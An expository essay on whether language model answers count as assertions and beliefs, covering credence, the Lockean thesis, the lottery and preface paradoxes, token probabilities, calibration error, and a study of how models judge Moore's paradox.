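# Whether language model assertions count as beliefs and how they relate to credences

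## Outright belief, credence and what a language model produces

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, computing a probability at each step for every piece that could come next. People who use or study these programs often say that a model thinks something, is sure of it or doubts it. Such descriptions mix two attitudes that philosophers distinguish, outright belief, which is all-or-nothing, and credence, which comes in degrees. They disagree about how the two relate in people, and about whether a model has either.

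Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra" without hedging. Its output probabilities give that answer 60%, with most of the rest on Sydney. When the user asks how sure it is, it answers "95%". Which of these, if any, reflects what the model believes?

### Belief, credence and assertion

Outright belief is the all-or-nothing attitude of taking a proposition to be true. Jackson (2020) sets out the usual picture in *The relationship between belief and credence*, on which a person can believe a proposition, disbelieve it or withhold judgement. Credence is a degree of confidence, represented by a number from 0 to 1. Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but her credence is about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second, a difference that is lost if we report only that she believes both.

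Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked out the modern notion of credence in the 1920s and 1930s, tied it to choice. On de Finetti's account, someone with a credence of 0.6 in Canberra regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if Canberra is the capital and nothing if it isn't. Roger Clarke, in his half of the exchange with Julia Staffel published as *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), argues that it is a mistake to think of a credence as a feeling of sureness. Ramsey rejected measuring credence by feeling because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. Tying credence to choice makes it hard to assign the model one in the Canberra case, because the 95% is a remark the model makes about itself, the 60% is a number used to pick its words, and neither figure alone shows what price the model would accept.

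The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting as claiming that something is the case. A person who guesses also presents something as true in a loose sense, so this description isn't enough to define assertion. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, adds that the speaker makes a commitment, becoming answerable for the truth of a proposition by explicitly presenting it as true. Among people, assertions are a fair guide to belief, and hedges to credence. Clarke's examples express increasing confidence, from "maybe the cat is on the mat" through "probably" to the bare sentence and then "definitely". On that scale, "Canberra" without a hedge expresses a credence nearer to 95% than to 60%. But the scale is based on human speakers. Philosophers dispute whether a model can assert anything, so the word "assertion" applies to model output only provisionally.

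### The Lockean thesis and two paradoxes

The Lockean thesis is the simplest account of how outright belief relates to credence. It says that believing a proposition is rational if and only if one's credence in it is above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a credence of 0.95 makes outright belief rational, and a credence of 0.6 does not. Jackson distinguishes this norm from the descriptive claim that a belief is a credence above the threshold. Someone who accepts only the norm can allow that people sometimes believe things they think improbable, and call them irrational for it.

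Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, raises the first difficulty. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Your credence that ticket 1 will lose should be 0.999, well over the threshold, so you should believe it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. Most people also find it hard to give up the principle that someone who should believe two things should believe both together. Applied repeatedly, this principle implies that you should believe all 1,000 tickets will lose, which you know to be false. The chance that even the first 101 tickets all lose is 0.899, which is already below the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.9995 doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a lottery with 10,000 tickets.

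David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) arises without a lottery. An author has checked each of the 300 claims in a book and has a credence of 0.99 in each. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole book is correct is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.05. Even with eleven claims, it would be below 0.9. The author should believe every claim but also believe, with a credence of 0.95, that the book contains a mistake.

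Philosophers have tried weakening the thesis in either direction. If high credence is necessary for rational belief but not sufficient, you needn't believe that your ticket will lose, but the author's belief in the whole book is still a problem. If high credence is sufficient but not necessary, the author's belief is no longer a problem, but the lottery is. Others give up the principle about conjunctions. Hannes Leitgeb requires a credence not only to be high but to stay high when the believer learns other things. Some, including Clarke, equate belief with credence 1. Clarke's sensitivism makes both belief and credence depend on the possibilities a believer takes seriously.

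The preface case applies quite directly to language models. A chat model might answer 300 questions without hedging and then, when a user asks, predict that some of the answers are wrong. If its credence in each answer is 0.99, the prediction follows from those credences, and the model isn't backing down from any of its answers.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how the network processes them. It first maps each token to a point in a space of many dimensions, where tokens that appear in similar contexts lie close together. A stack of processing blocks then adjusts those points based on the rest of the text. A final layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit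 means the token is more likely to come next.

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A toy model with a three-token vocabulary might assign logits of 1.79 to "Canberra", 1.10 to "Sydney" and 0 to "Melbourne". The exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Since *e* to any power is positive, every token gets a probability above 0 and below 1, although computers sometimes round a tiny value down to zero. A fourth token, "banana", with a logit of −10 would still get a probability of four or five in a million. If belief required credence 1, and these numbers were the model's credences, the model would believe nothing.

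The program then picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one. Over 100 fresh runs, the toy model would output "Canberra" about 60 times and "Sydney" about 30, and its answers would be equally unhedged. A setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, changes those probabilities. At a temperature of 0.8, the 60% becomes about 65%. Many experimenters always take the most likely token instead of sampling, which here would produce "Canberra" every time.

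Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. They then train it further to behave as an assistant, usually on example conversations and often on judgements about which of two replies is better. This second stage also changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared base and chat-trained versions of three open models on how closely their outputs followed five target distributions. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), the chat-trained version was further from the targets than the base version by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. The base models did not match the targets very well either, but a Qwen model with extensive further training on text other than instructions showed no such decline. *Mapping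 from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of the older Llama 2 varied more with the phrasing of a question than the base version did. A probability of 60% in a chat model therefore reflects both a prediction of text and what its trainers rewarded.

### Measuring a model's confidence

The most direct measure is token probability, the probability the model assigns to the text of its answer. It works well when the whole answer is one token, as with the letters of a multiple-choice test. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model might otherwise answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one string is not the probability of the answer. Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer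 fixed and averaged its token probabilities, once after a bare question and once after the prompt that had originally produced it. The mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. A common variant avoids some of these problems by showing the model a proposed answer and measuring the probability it assigns to "true".

An experimenter can deal with the problem of wording by asking the model the same question many times, grouping the replies by meaning and counting each group. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies per question, so if 30 of them meant "Canberra", that answer would have a frequency of 60%.

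Verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "fairly confident". The model also assigns probabilities to other answers it could have given. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin a number with "0.", then uses the probabilities of the ten possible next digits to calculate an average, counting each digit as the middle of its range (0.95 for "9"). If "9" had 70% probability and "6" had 30%, the model would usually state a figure of 0.9 or higher, but the average would be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86.

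A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property, such as truth or falsity, from a model's activations (the numbers passing through the network as it processes text) rather than from its answers. The signal it picks up may not be the model's confidence. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. On factual questions, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe became informative, in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set.

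Internal confidence here means an estimate of confidence drawn from token probabilities, repeated samples or activations, none of which relies on what the model says about itself. Treating any of these estimates as a credence also requires a bridge principle, a rule for deciding which quantity counts as the credence.

### Calibration and its error measure

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims held with 80% confidence are true. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, the experimenter sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

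Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It gets 45 of the first group right, which is 75%, a gap of 0.15. It gets 26 of the second group right, which is 65%, a gap of 0.05. Weighted by group size, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Since the model got 71 answers right, it could have had zero error by giving every answer 71% confidence, but its confidence would then have been useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Something similar happens in practice. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence, after rescaling, had a lower calibration error than agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

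Chat training tends to make calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models of up to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. On average, chat training raised accuracy from 68% to 72% but also raised calibration error from about 0.06 to 0.19, and presenting the question as a conversation raised the error to 0.22. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this happens because preference training doesn't push models to correct their confidence the way training on text prediction does. A model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could predict text better by lowering its confidence, so prediction training pushes it to do so. In one family of Mistral models, the version trained only on example conversations stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version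 with added preference training did not. Even base models became poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step through mathematics, so chat training can't be the only cause.

### Three questions to keep apart

Checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy requires comparing many of its answers with the facts. A single correct answer, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", fits a confidence of 60% as well as one of 95%.

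Whether a model's statements match its internal confidence is a separate question from whether they are accurate. If a model says "95%" when its internal confidence is 60%, the 35-point gap would be the same even if Australia's capital were Sydney. Good calibration would not guarantee a match either. Keeling and Street quote a warning by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Its stated probabilities would then fit the facts but would not be evidence of the model's own state.

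A model's answers to different questions may not be consistent with each other. Ghosh and colleagues asked small Qwen models for their confidence as a percentage and also let them choose between answering, for one point if right and minus two if wrong, and passing, for zero. With a credence of *p*, answering earns 3*p* − 2 points on average, so a model with a credence above two-thirds should answer, and at 0.9 the expected gain is 0.7. The models stated 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but passed in 26.8% of those cases. These two replies are inconsistent if both express the same credence, though models this small may have misread the scoring rule.

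A clash also requires both questions to leave the same possibilities open. If a quiz offers the toy model only Canberra and Sydney, its 60% and 30% rescale to 67% and 33%. Its confidence in Canberra rises by seven percentage points, but this is not inconsistent, because the quiz excludes Melbourne.

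## Arguments over whether a model's assertion can express a belief

When someone says "Canberra is the capital of Australia", we normally take the sentence to express a belief. A model's answer expresses that belief only if the model can make assertions, can have beliefs, and says "Canberra" because it believes that Canberra is the capital. Even people can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. An actor may believe a line in a play and still assert nothing by speaking it. A liar has beliefs and makes assertions, but doesn't say what she believes. So proving that models have beliefs wouldn't prove that their answers express them, and a model that can't assert anything might still have beliefs.

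### What assertion requires

Many philosophers explain assertion by a rule about when it is proper. According to the knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defended, you should assert something only if you know it. The belief norm requires only that you believe it, and other versions require justification or truth. A common argument for the knowledge norm uses the lottery from Kyburg's paradox. Before the draw, it sounds wrong to tell a friend flatly that her ticket will lose, even if the chance of losing is 99.9%, and a natural explanation is that you don't know it will lose.

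If the model's 60% for Canberra is a credence, its flat answer probably breaks the knowledge norm, even though the answer is true. Whether it breaks the belief norm depends on how much confidence belief requires, and some philosophers think that belief and assertion both require very little. But a speaker can break a norm of assertion and still assert something, as liars do. The question for models is whether the norm applies to them at all, in the way that the rules of chess apply even to a player who cheats.

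On a commitment account such as Marsili's, a speaker who asserts a claim takes on obligations to defend it against reasonable challenges, give her reasons, avoid contradicting it a moment later and withdraw it if it proves unsupported. Green (2023), in *On the Genealogy and Potential Abuse of Assertoric Norms*, argues that this commitment has several dimensions, which would allow a speaker to have some of them and lack others. A chat model can produce much of the outward behavior these obligations call for. When asked why it said "Canberra", it will give reasons, and it will usually retract the answer if a user shows it good evidence that the answer is wrong. The dispute is over whether this behavior makes the model answerable for anything.

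### The case for and against models as asserters

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, people keep using chatbots because their output is informative often enough, so being informative is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Second, chatbots defend and explain what they have said, as asserters do. Third, people already distinguish between the things a chatbot does with text. They accept a false sentence in a short story they asked for, but they call the same sentence a "hallucination" when it answers a factual question, and this complaint presupposes that the chatbot presented the sentence as fact.

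Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept part of this but still conclude that current models can't assert. They require an asserter to produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are. A base model trained only to continue text fails this requirement, while a model further trained for correctness may pass. They also require that the people an asserter deals with can sanction it. Williams and Bayne explain that, for this to be possible, listeners must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to that tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users do track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings makes some chatbots sensitive to such judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a chatbot has interests that losing credibility could harm. They compare it with a thermometer that recalibrates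 itself after enough people press a button marked "wrong", which responds to criticism but wouldn't ordinarily be said to assert the temperature.

This argument depends mostly on the interests condition, which is open to doubt. A recluse who has stopped caring what anyone thinks of him can still assert that it's raining. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he has other interests, which a bad reputation would harm whether he cares about it or not. That answer saves the condition but makes the ability to assert depend on having some kind of welfare, which is harder to establish than anything about the use of language. Reto Gubelmann also denies that models perform speech acts, arguing that they have no interests of their own and can't form the intentions that speaking requires.

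Other objections concern the speaker's mental states. On Paul Grice's classic analysis, someone who asserts something intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. Models have had mixed results on tests of reasoning about other people's mental states. But young children would also fail to meet Grice's conditions, and Williams and Bayne cite evidence that adults often rely on something much cruder.

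Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues on moral grounds that language models can't assert. In the best cases of assertion, a speaker passes on knowledge because she cares about getting things right for her listener. He calls this attitude discursive respect, and defines it as a disposition to give the listener's conversational goal its proper weight and to act accordingly. In a joint project, this respect must be mutual, or one party is free riding on the other's effort. So if a model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it respect in return. Almotahari holds that users owe models no respect, so models can't have discursive respect and can't be the cooperative speakers that he thinks assertion requires.

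He also responds to those who fall back on "quasi-assertion", a speech act that works like assertion without the human attitudes. He argues that if quasi-assertion passes on knowledge without cooperation, it does so in a fundamentally different way from human speech, perhaps as a reliable clock does. But he concedes that his narrow use of "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology. A broader kind of speech act, one that presents something as true, may be enough for asking whether a model's answer can conflict with its stated confidence.

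Several philosophers have looked for a position in between. Philip Nickel compares a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop for flour, where she speaks the words of a request that is his. By analogy, a chatbot's assertions would belong to a company or a user, and "Canberra" would express the company's belief if it expressed anyone's. The analogy fits a police department that has agreed to stand behind every fine its software issues, but it fits a general chatbot poorly, because nobody reads or endorses its replies in advance. Fintan Mallory instead proposes that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who asserts things. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot would differ from a calculator only in how well it serves as a prop.

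Williams and Bayne's own proposal starts from a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only in part. They call such a speaker a proto-asserter and place chatbots in the same category. A chatbot may well understand what words mean better than a toddler does, but a toddler has a body and a life with other people. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel deny that assertion can come in degrees and hold that a speaker has either asserted something or hasn't. This is hard to accept in the toddler's case, because it would mean that she began to assert at a particular moment. If Williams and Bayne are right, a chatbot can commit itself a little to what it says, and contradicting itself would be a fault to some degree.

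### Whether the output means anything

Asserting something also requires meaningful words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have no meaning, because meaning depends on intentions of a kind that models lack.

In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it's a piece of sports equipment, and her listeners would naturally take her to mean that kind of bat, yet most people judge that she said something false. Her intention seems to have fixed what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to unambiguous words. Any set of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and a speaker's beliefs and intentions are needed to tie the marks to one of them. These attitudes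 don't need to be conscious. A speaker has them if her concepts match her words in the right way and explain why she uses those words.

They give several reasons why a model lacks even implicit attitudes of this kind. The program that cuts text into tokens goes by frequency rather than meaning, so "bat" gets the same code in a cricket report as in a book about caves. The network would process amino acids or a user's browsing history in the same way, so nothing in it marks its input as language. And because training rewards predicting tokens, if the model has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens go together.

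The point about "bat" is true only of the network's input. The processing blocks adjust each token's position according to the words around it, so a later layer can represent the two meanings of "bat" differently. Whether a model has implicit beliefs is also partly an empirical question on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, because they describe an implicit belief as consisting of internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with the properties of those things. Williams and Bayne cite several studies that found correspondences between the activations of text-only models and structures in the world. It is still disputed whether these correspondences amount to representing bats or only the statistics of the word "bat".

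Some critics reject the premise about intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who first hears of the mathematician Peano from an unreliable website that says he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. Her word refers to him because she got it from people who used it for him, and a model also gets its words from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. As Saul Kripke pointed out, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark hasn't referred to the emperor.

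A photocopy of a book means something even though the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how even new text from a model might inherit meaning from human writing in a similar way. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* traces the meaning to the intentions behind the model's design instead. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to the photocopier comparison by imagining a community that writes all the sentences of English but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on this community's text would be the same as one trained on ours, so its output can't be sensitive to what the text means. But it's hard to see why people who meant different things would write exactly the same sentences.

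Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people learn from chatbots by reading a meaning, which they call ersatz meaning, into the output. On their view, a chatbot's answer "Canberra" and its later "I'm 60% sure" can't strictly conflict, because neither means anything, but a user's readings of them can. Experimenters can still compare those readings, so most tests of consistency can be run even on this sceptical view.

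### Whether a model can believe

*Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects one argument that models have beliefs as too simple. The argument is that models know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. The paper objects that anyone who doubts that models believe things will also doubt that they know things. It also raises a difficulty that remains even if a model's internal states represent the world. A belief is defective if it is false, but that standard may not apply to a state that serves only to predict text. A model that correctly predicts the next line of a flat-earth pamphlet has succeeded, even if the line is false.

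Murray Shanahan makes a similar objection in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). A model may assign a high probability to "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but knowing that this word is likely to come next isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He argues that the bare model has no notion of truth because it lacks the means to use the concept as people do. He thinks this largely applies to a simple question-answering system built on the model too, because it doesn't live in the world its sentences are about and can't, for example, look in a pot to see whether it is full of water.

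The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply that a system trained only to predict text may still track the truth, because tracking the truth can be a good way to predict. A model that has stored only the Rwanda sentence can complete that sentence, but one that represents where the countries lie can also predict travel plans, border reports and answers to questions nobody has written down before. Evolution likewise selected animals for reproduction rather than accurate beliefs, but accurate beliefs help animals survive and breed.

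This answers the claim that next-word prediction rules out belief, but it doesn't show that any model has beliefs. A good predictor also has to anticipate the lies, mistakes and fiction in text. It might represent that Canberra is Australia's capital and still output "Sydney" when the preceding text seems to be written by a confused tourist. Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether models have beliefs as an empirical question, and when they tested early probes for truth, they found them unreliable.

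Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says he was urging caution, not taking a metaphysical position on belief. He thinks the need for caution gradually lessens as developers add abilities, such as taking in images or acting in the world and responding to what happens. It would be unreasonable to hold models to a standard that people don't meet, and *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) points out that many strict definitions of belief would exclude real beliefs that people hold. One of its tests was whether changing one of a model's beliefs also changed the others that followed from it.

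A model's inner workings matter much less under interpretationism, a view associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. As Lederman and Mahowald define it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions roughly if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. People meet this definition, while apples don't. They argue that the view also supports attributing beliefs and intentions to models, because models sometimes coin names for new things and then use them, which is easier to explain by what a model believes and intends than by the details of its implementation. Simon Goldstein and Lederman have used the same view to ask what ChatGPT wants.

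Interpretationists attribute beliefs on the basis of actions as well as words. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a language agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and act in a simulated town. The agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it is natural to explain its later actions by saying that it wanted a party and had beliefs about how to hold one. A chatbot that only answers questions provides less behavior to interpret. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Goldstein and Levinstein draw a tentative conclusion about models' dispositions to act and say that the data is not decisive.

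An interpreter would have trouble with the toy model, which sometimes answers "Canberra" and sometimes "Sydney." The belief that Canberra is the capital explains the "Canberra" answers but not the "Sydney" ones. An interpreter might instead give the model a credence of 0.6, but would then have to explain why it states every answer flatly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) belongs to this line of work because it asks whether a single degree of belief predicts a model's decisions.

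Eric Schwitzgebel's superficialism also defines belief without reference to the underlying mechanism. On this view, believing that Canberra is the capital means having enough of the right surface dispositions, such as saying so when asked, flying to Canberra to visit the parliament and being surprised to hear otherwise. Someone with only some of these dispositions may be in an in-between state, and there needn't be a further fact about whether she really believes it. A chat model has many of the verbal dispositions and few of the others. A superficialist can simply describe which ones it has, including any tendency to say "95%" while behaving as if the figure were 60%.

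David Chalmers avoids the dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by describing models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has a mind. An interpretationist would say that belief is nothing more than this, while someone who thinks belief requires consciousness can accept that a model has quasi-beliefs but deny that it has beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. That seems right if we are asking what we owe to a model. It is much less pressing if we are asking whether two of its answers are consistent, because quasi-beliefs can contradict each other just as beliefs can.

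### Whether the belief explains the answer

Even if a model can both assert and believe, its answer may not come from a belief. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, distinguishes conversing from merely emitting text by the speaker's reasons. People ask questions because they want to know something and think the hearer may know the answer. A model's answer "Canberra" expresses a belief only if that belief helped produce it.

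Random sampling complicates this. The toy model's probabilities are the same whether it says "Sydney" or "Canberra", and only the random draw differs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast this with a human speaker, who may choose among several phrasings but normally picks from ones that express the same thought. If the model believes that Canberra is the capital, its "Sydney" is something like a slip of the tongue. But if a person made that slip three times in ten, we would doubt that they held the belief.

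There is some evidence that a model's internal states can play the right causal role. Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found directions in the activations of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activations along those directions made the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. The experiments don't show that these directions drive every unhedged answer in ordinary conversation, where a tendency to please the user or the style of the preceding text may matter more.

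### Who the believer is

Suppose a model tells one user that Australia's capital is Canberra and another that it's Sydney. If a person gave both answers, we'd say she had contradicted herself or changed her mind. To say the same of a model, we first have to decide what "the model" refers to.

It would be absurd to say that a trained network, the fixed set of numbers that produces every reply, contradicts itself whenever it writes a dialogue. But that follows if the network, the obvious candidate, is the believer. The two conflicting answers would then both be its own, and so would the lines it produces for flat-earthers in stories and for both sides of mock debates.

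Congdon lists the other candidates that Chalmers considers: the hardware that runs the model, a "virtual instance" of the model spread over many machines, and a thread, which is tied to one conversation. Chalmers favours the thread. On his view, a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the memory of that conversation. The two users therefore spoke to two different believers who disagreed, and neither contradicted itself. A contradiction would require both answers in one conversation. Even there, a "regenerate" button causes difficulties, because it produces two threads that share the same earlier messages.

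A third approach attributes beliefs to a persona, the character that a model plays. Developers train chat models to present a fairly stable assistant, and if this assistant is the same character in every conversation, its answers to the two users conflict after all. If one user had asked the model to play a tourist who knows nothing about Australia, the answer "Sydney" would be the tourist's rather than the assistant's. Treating the persona as the believer gives the most natural verdicts in these cases, but the persona is the hardest candidate to identify precisely, since a model can gradually drift out of character.

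The choice of believer affects how to interpret a standard measure of confidence. An experimenter who gets "Canberra" in 30 of 50 fresh conversations usually treats the 60% as a measure of one believer's uncertainty. If each conversation is a separate believer, the experimenter has polled 50 believers, all of whom could be certain of their answers even though only 60% say "Canberra". On Chalmers's view, then, a mismatch between that 60% and a stated confidence of 95% in one conversation doesn't by itself show that any believer is inconsistent. It might show inconsistency if the believer is the network or a stable persona.

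### Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore noticed that a person can't sensibly say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that asserting the first half represents the speaker as believing it, and the second half denies that belief. The oddness disappears when the speaker isn't asserting. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this to test whether language models understand the connection between assertion and belief.

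They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each with step-by-step reasoning off and on. For each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", the models judged how sensible three sentences from a speaker called Robin were. Each sentence stated the proposition and then added "but I don't believe that" (the Moorean sentence), "but that's okay" (the harmless one) or "but it isn't" (the contradiction). Overall, the models ranked the Moorean sentence as less sensible than the harmless one and more sensible than the contradiction, as people do. The only exception was Haiku with reasoning.

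To test whether the models had simply memorised that sentences of this shape are bad, the experimenters reworded the second half or put other material between the halves. The models were generally no more willing to accept the result. The experimenters then kept the sentence but changed the situation. A teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet aloud and add a comment, and Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it. This raised acceptance by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for the harmless sentence. When Robin instead said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which wasn't on her worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the models were therefore responding to Robin's reading aloud, not just to the classroom setting.

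Zheng and colleagues next asked how the models arrive at these judgements. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model in which a listener interprets a sentence by asking in which situations a speaker would say it:

$$S(u \mid s) \propto \frac{A(s,u)}{N(u)}, \qquad L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s)$$

Here *S* is the probability that a speaker in situation *s* says sentence *u*. *A* is 1 if the norms of her speech act permit the sentence and 0 if they don't. *N* is the number of situations in which the sentence is literally true, and the speaker prefers sentences that are true in fewer situations. *L* is the probability the listener assigns to each situation after hearing the sentence, and *P* is the situation's probability beforehand.

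Take four equally likely situations. The gate is closed in the first three:

- Robin has seen that it is closed and believes it.
- She has no evidence and no view.
- She has seen that it is closed, but a feeling makes her believe it's open.
- The gate is open, she knows this, and she is reading "The side gate is closed" from a sheet.

The Moorean sentence is literally true where Robin has no view and where she goes by her feeling, so a listener who considers only literal meaning gives each a probability of 50%. A norm of asserting only what your evidence supports rules the sentence out where she has no evidence and permits it where the feeling overrides what she saw. Reading aloud permits it in the last case, where she may say either the plain sentence, which is true in three situations, or the Moorean one, which is true in two. Their weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so she says the plain sentence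 40% of the time and the Moorean one 60%. A listener who reasons about such a speaker will conclude that Robin is either reading aloud or going by her feeling. If the norm is to assert only what you believe, only reading aloud remains possible.

The experimenters extended this to 12 situations, which they drew from the models' suggestions about why Robin might say each sentence. Using 50 of the propositions, they had every model rate how likely Robin was to say each sentence in each situation, and how likely each situation was given what she said. For the Qwen and Gemma models and Haiku, the ratings of what Robin would say fitted the belief norm best. When Robin had seen a closed gate but felt that it was open, these models rated her as likely to say it was open. With reasoning, the K2 models' ratings fitted the evidence norm and the belief norm equally well.

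The listener ratings often didn't match the speaker. Without reasoning, models accepted the Moorean sentence in 2% to 34% of the situations where their own speaker would never utter it, depending on the family. With reasoning, the range was 27% to 58%. Only Qwen 4B and two K2 models matched in every situation without reasoning, and only one of those K2 models did with reasoning.

When the Moorean sentence appeared out of context, the models rejected it by invoking a rule in 70% of the relevant chains of reasoning from the 1,741 traces. They either named Moore's paradox or stated that sincere assertion implies belief. They never reasoned from Robin's evidence and belief to what she was entitled to assert in any setting. In the feeling case, where the experimenters count the sentence as acceptable, Haiku mentioned the rule every time and rejected the sentence because of it about half the time.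 Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. As the study acknowledges, written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation behind an answer. In many of the mismatches, the experimenters also count the listener's verdict as correct, so the speaker may be too strict. And since no people took the speaker and listener tests, we don't know how closely people's two sets of ratings would agree.

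In all of these tests, Robin speaks and the model judges what Robin says. Someone can know the rules of an auction well enough to say which bids are valid without ever making a bid, and a model could likewise judge Robin's sentences perfectly without being answerable for any of its own. It is also possible to make assertions without being able to judge them in this way. The toddler who says "zoo!" could not understand Moore's sentence, but she may already be telling us where she went.

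## Reading a credence from output probabilities

If a model can have beliefs, an experimenter who wants to measure how strongly it holds one has to start from the network's token probabilities. These concern what text will follow, whereas a credence concerns whether something is true. In the earlier case of the confused tourist, a model could give "Sydney" a high probability without being at all confident that Sydney is the capital. Longer texts also tend to have lower probabilities. Keeling and Street calculate that a text of 50 words, each with a probability of 0.8, has an overall probability of about 0.000014, but a claim doesn't become less credible because it takes more words to state.

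### Do models have credences to measure?

Keeling and Street defend three claims. The first, a semantic claim, is that researchers mean it literally when they say a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The statement can't be shorthand for next-token probabilities, because it is about who directed a film, not which word comes next. Many researchers also say they want models to be honest about their own internal states. That goal presupposes a state for the number to match or misrepresent, which suggests they mean more than that they can extract a useful, well-calibrated number. This is good evidence of what researchers intend, though they could all be mistaken.

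The second claim, a metaphysical one, is that models plausibly have credences but the evidence is inconclusive. Here a credence is a real internal state that helps to cause behaviour, not a mathematical summary of an agent's choices. A model can find its way around a simulated space with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Credences might explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true, so the network carries some information about truth. But a probe could also succeed if the model had only desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like representation of truth might not come in degrees.

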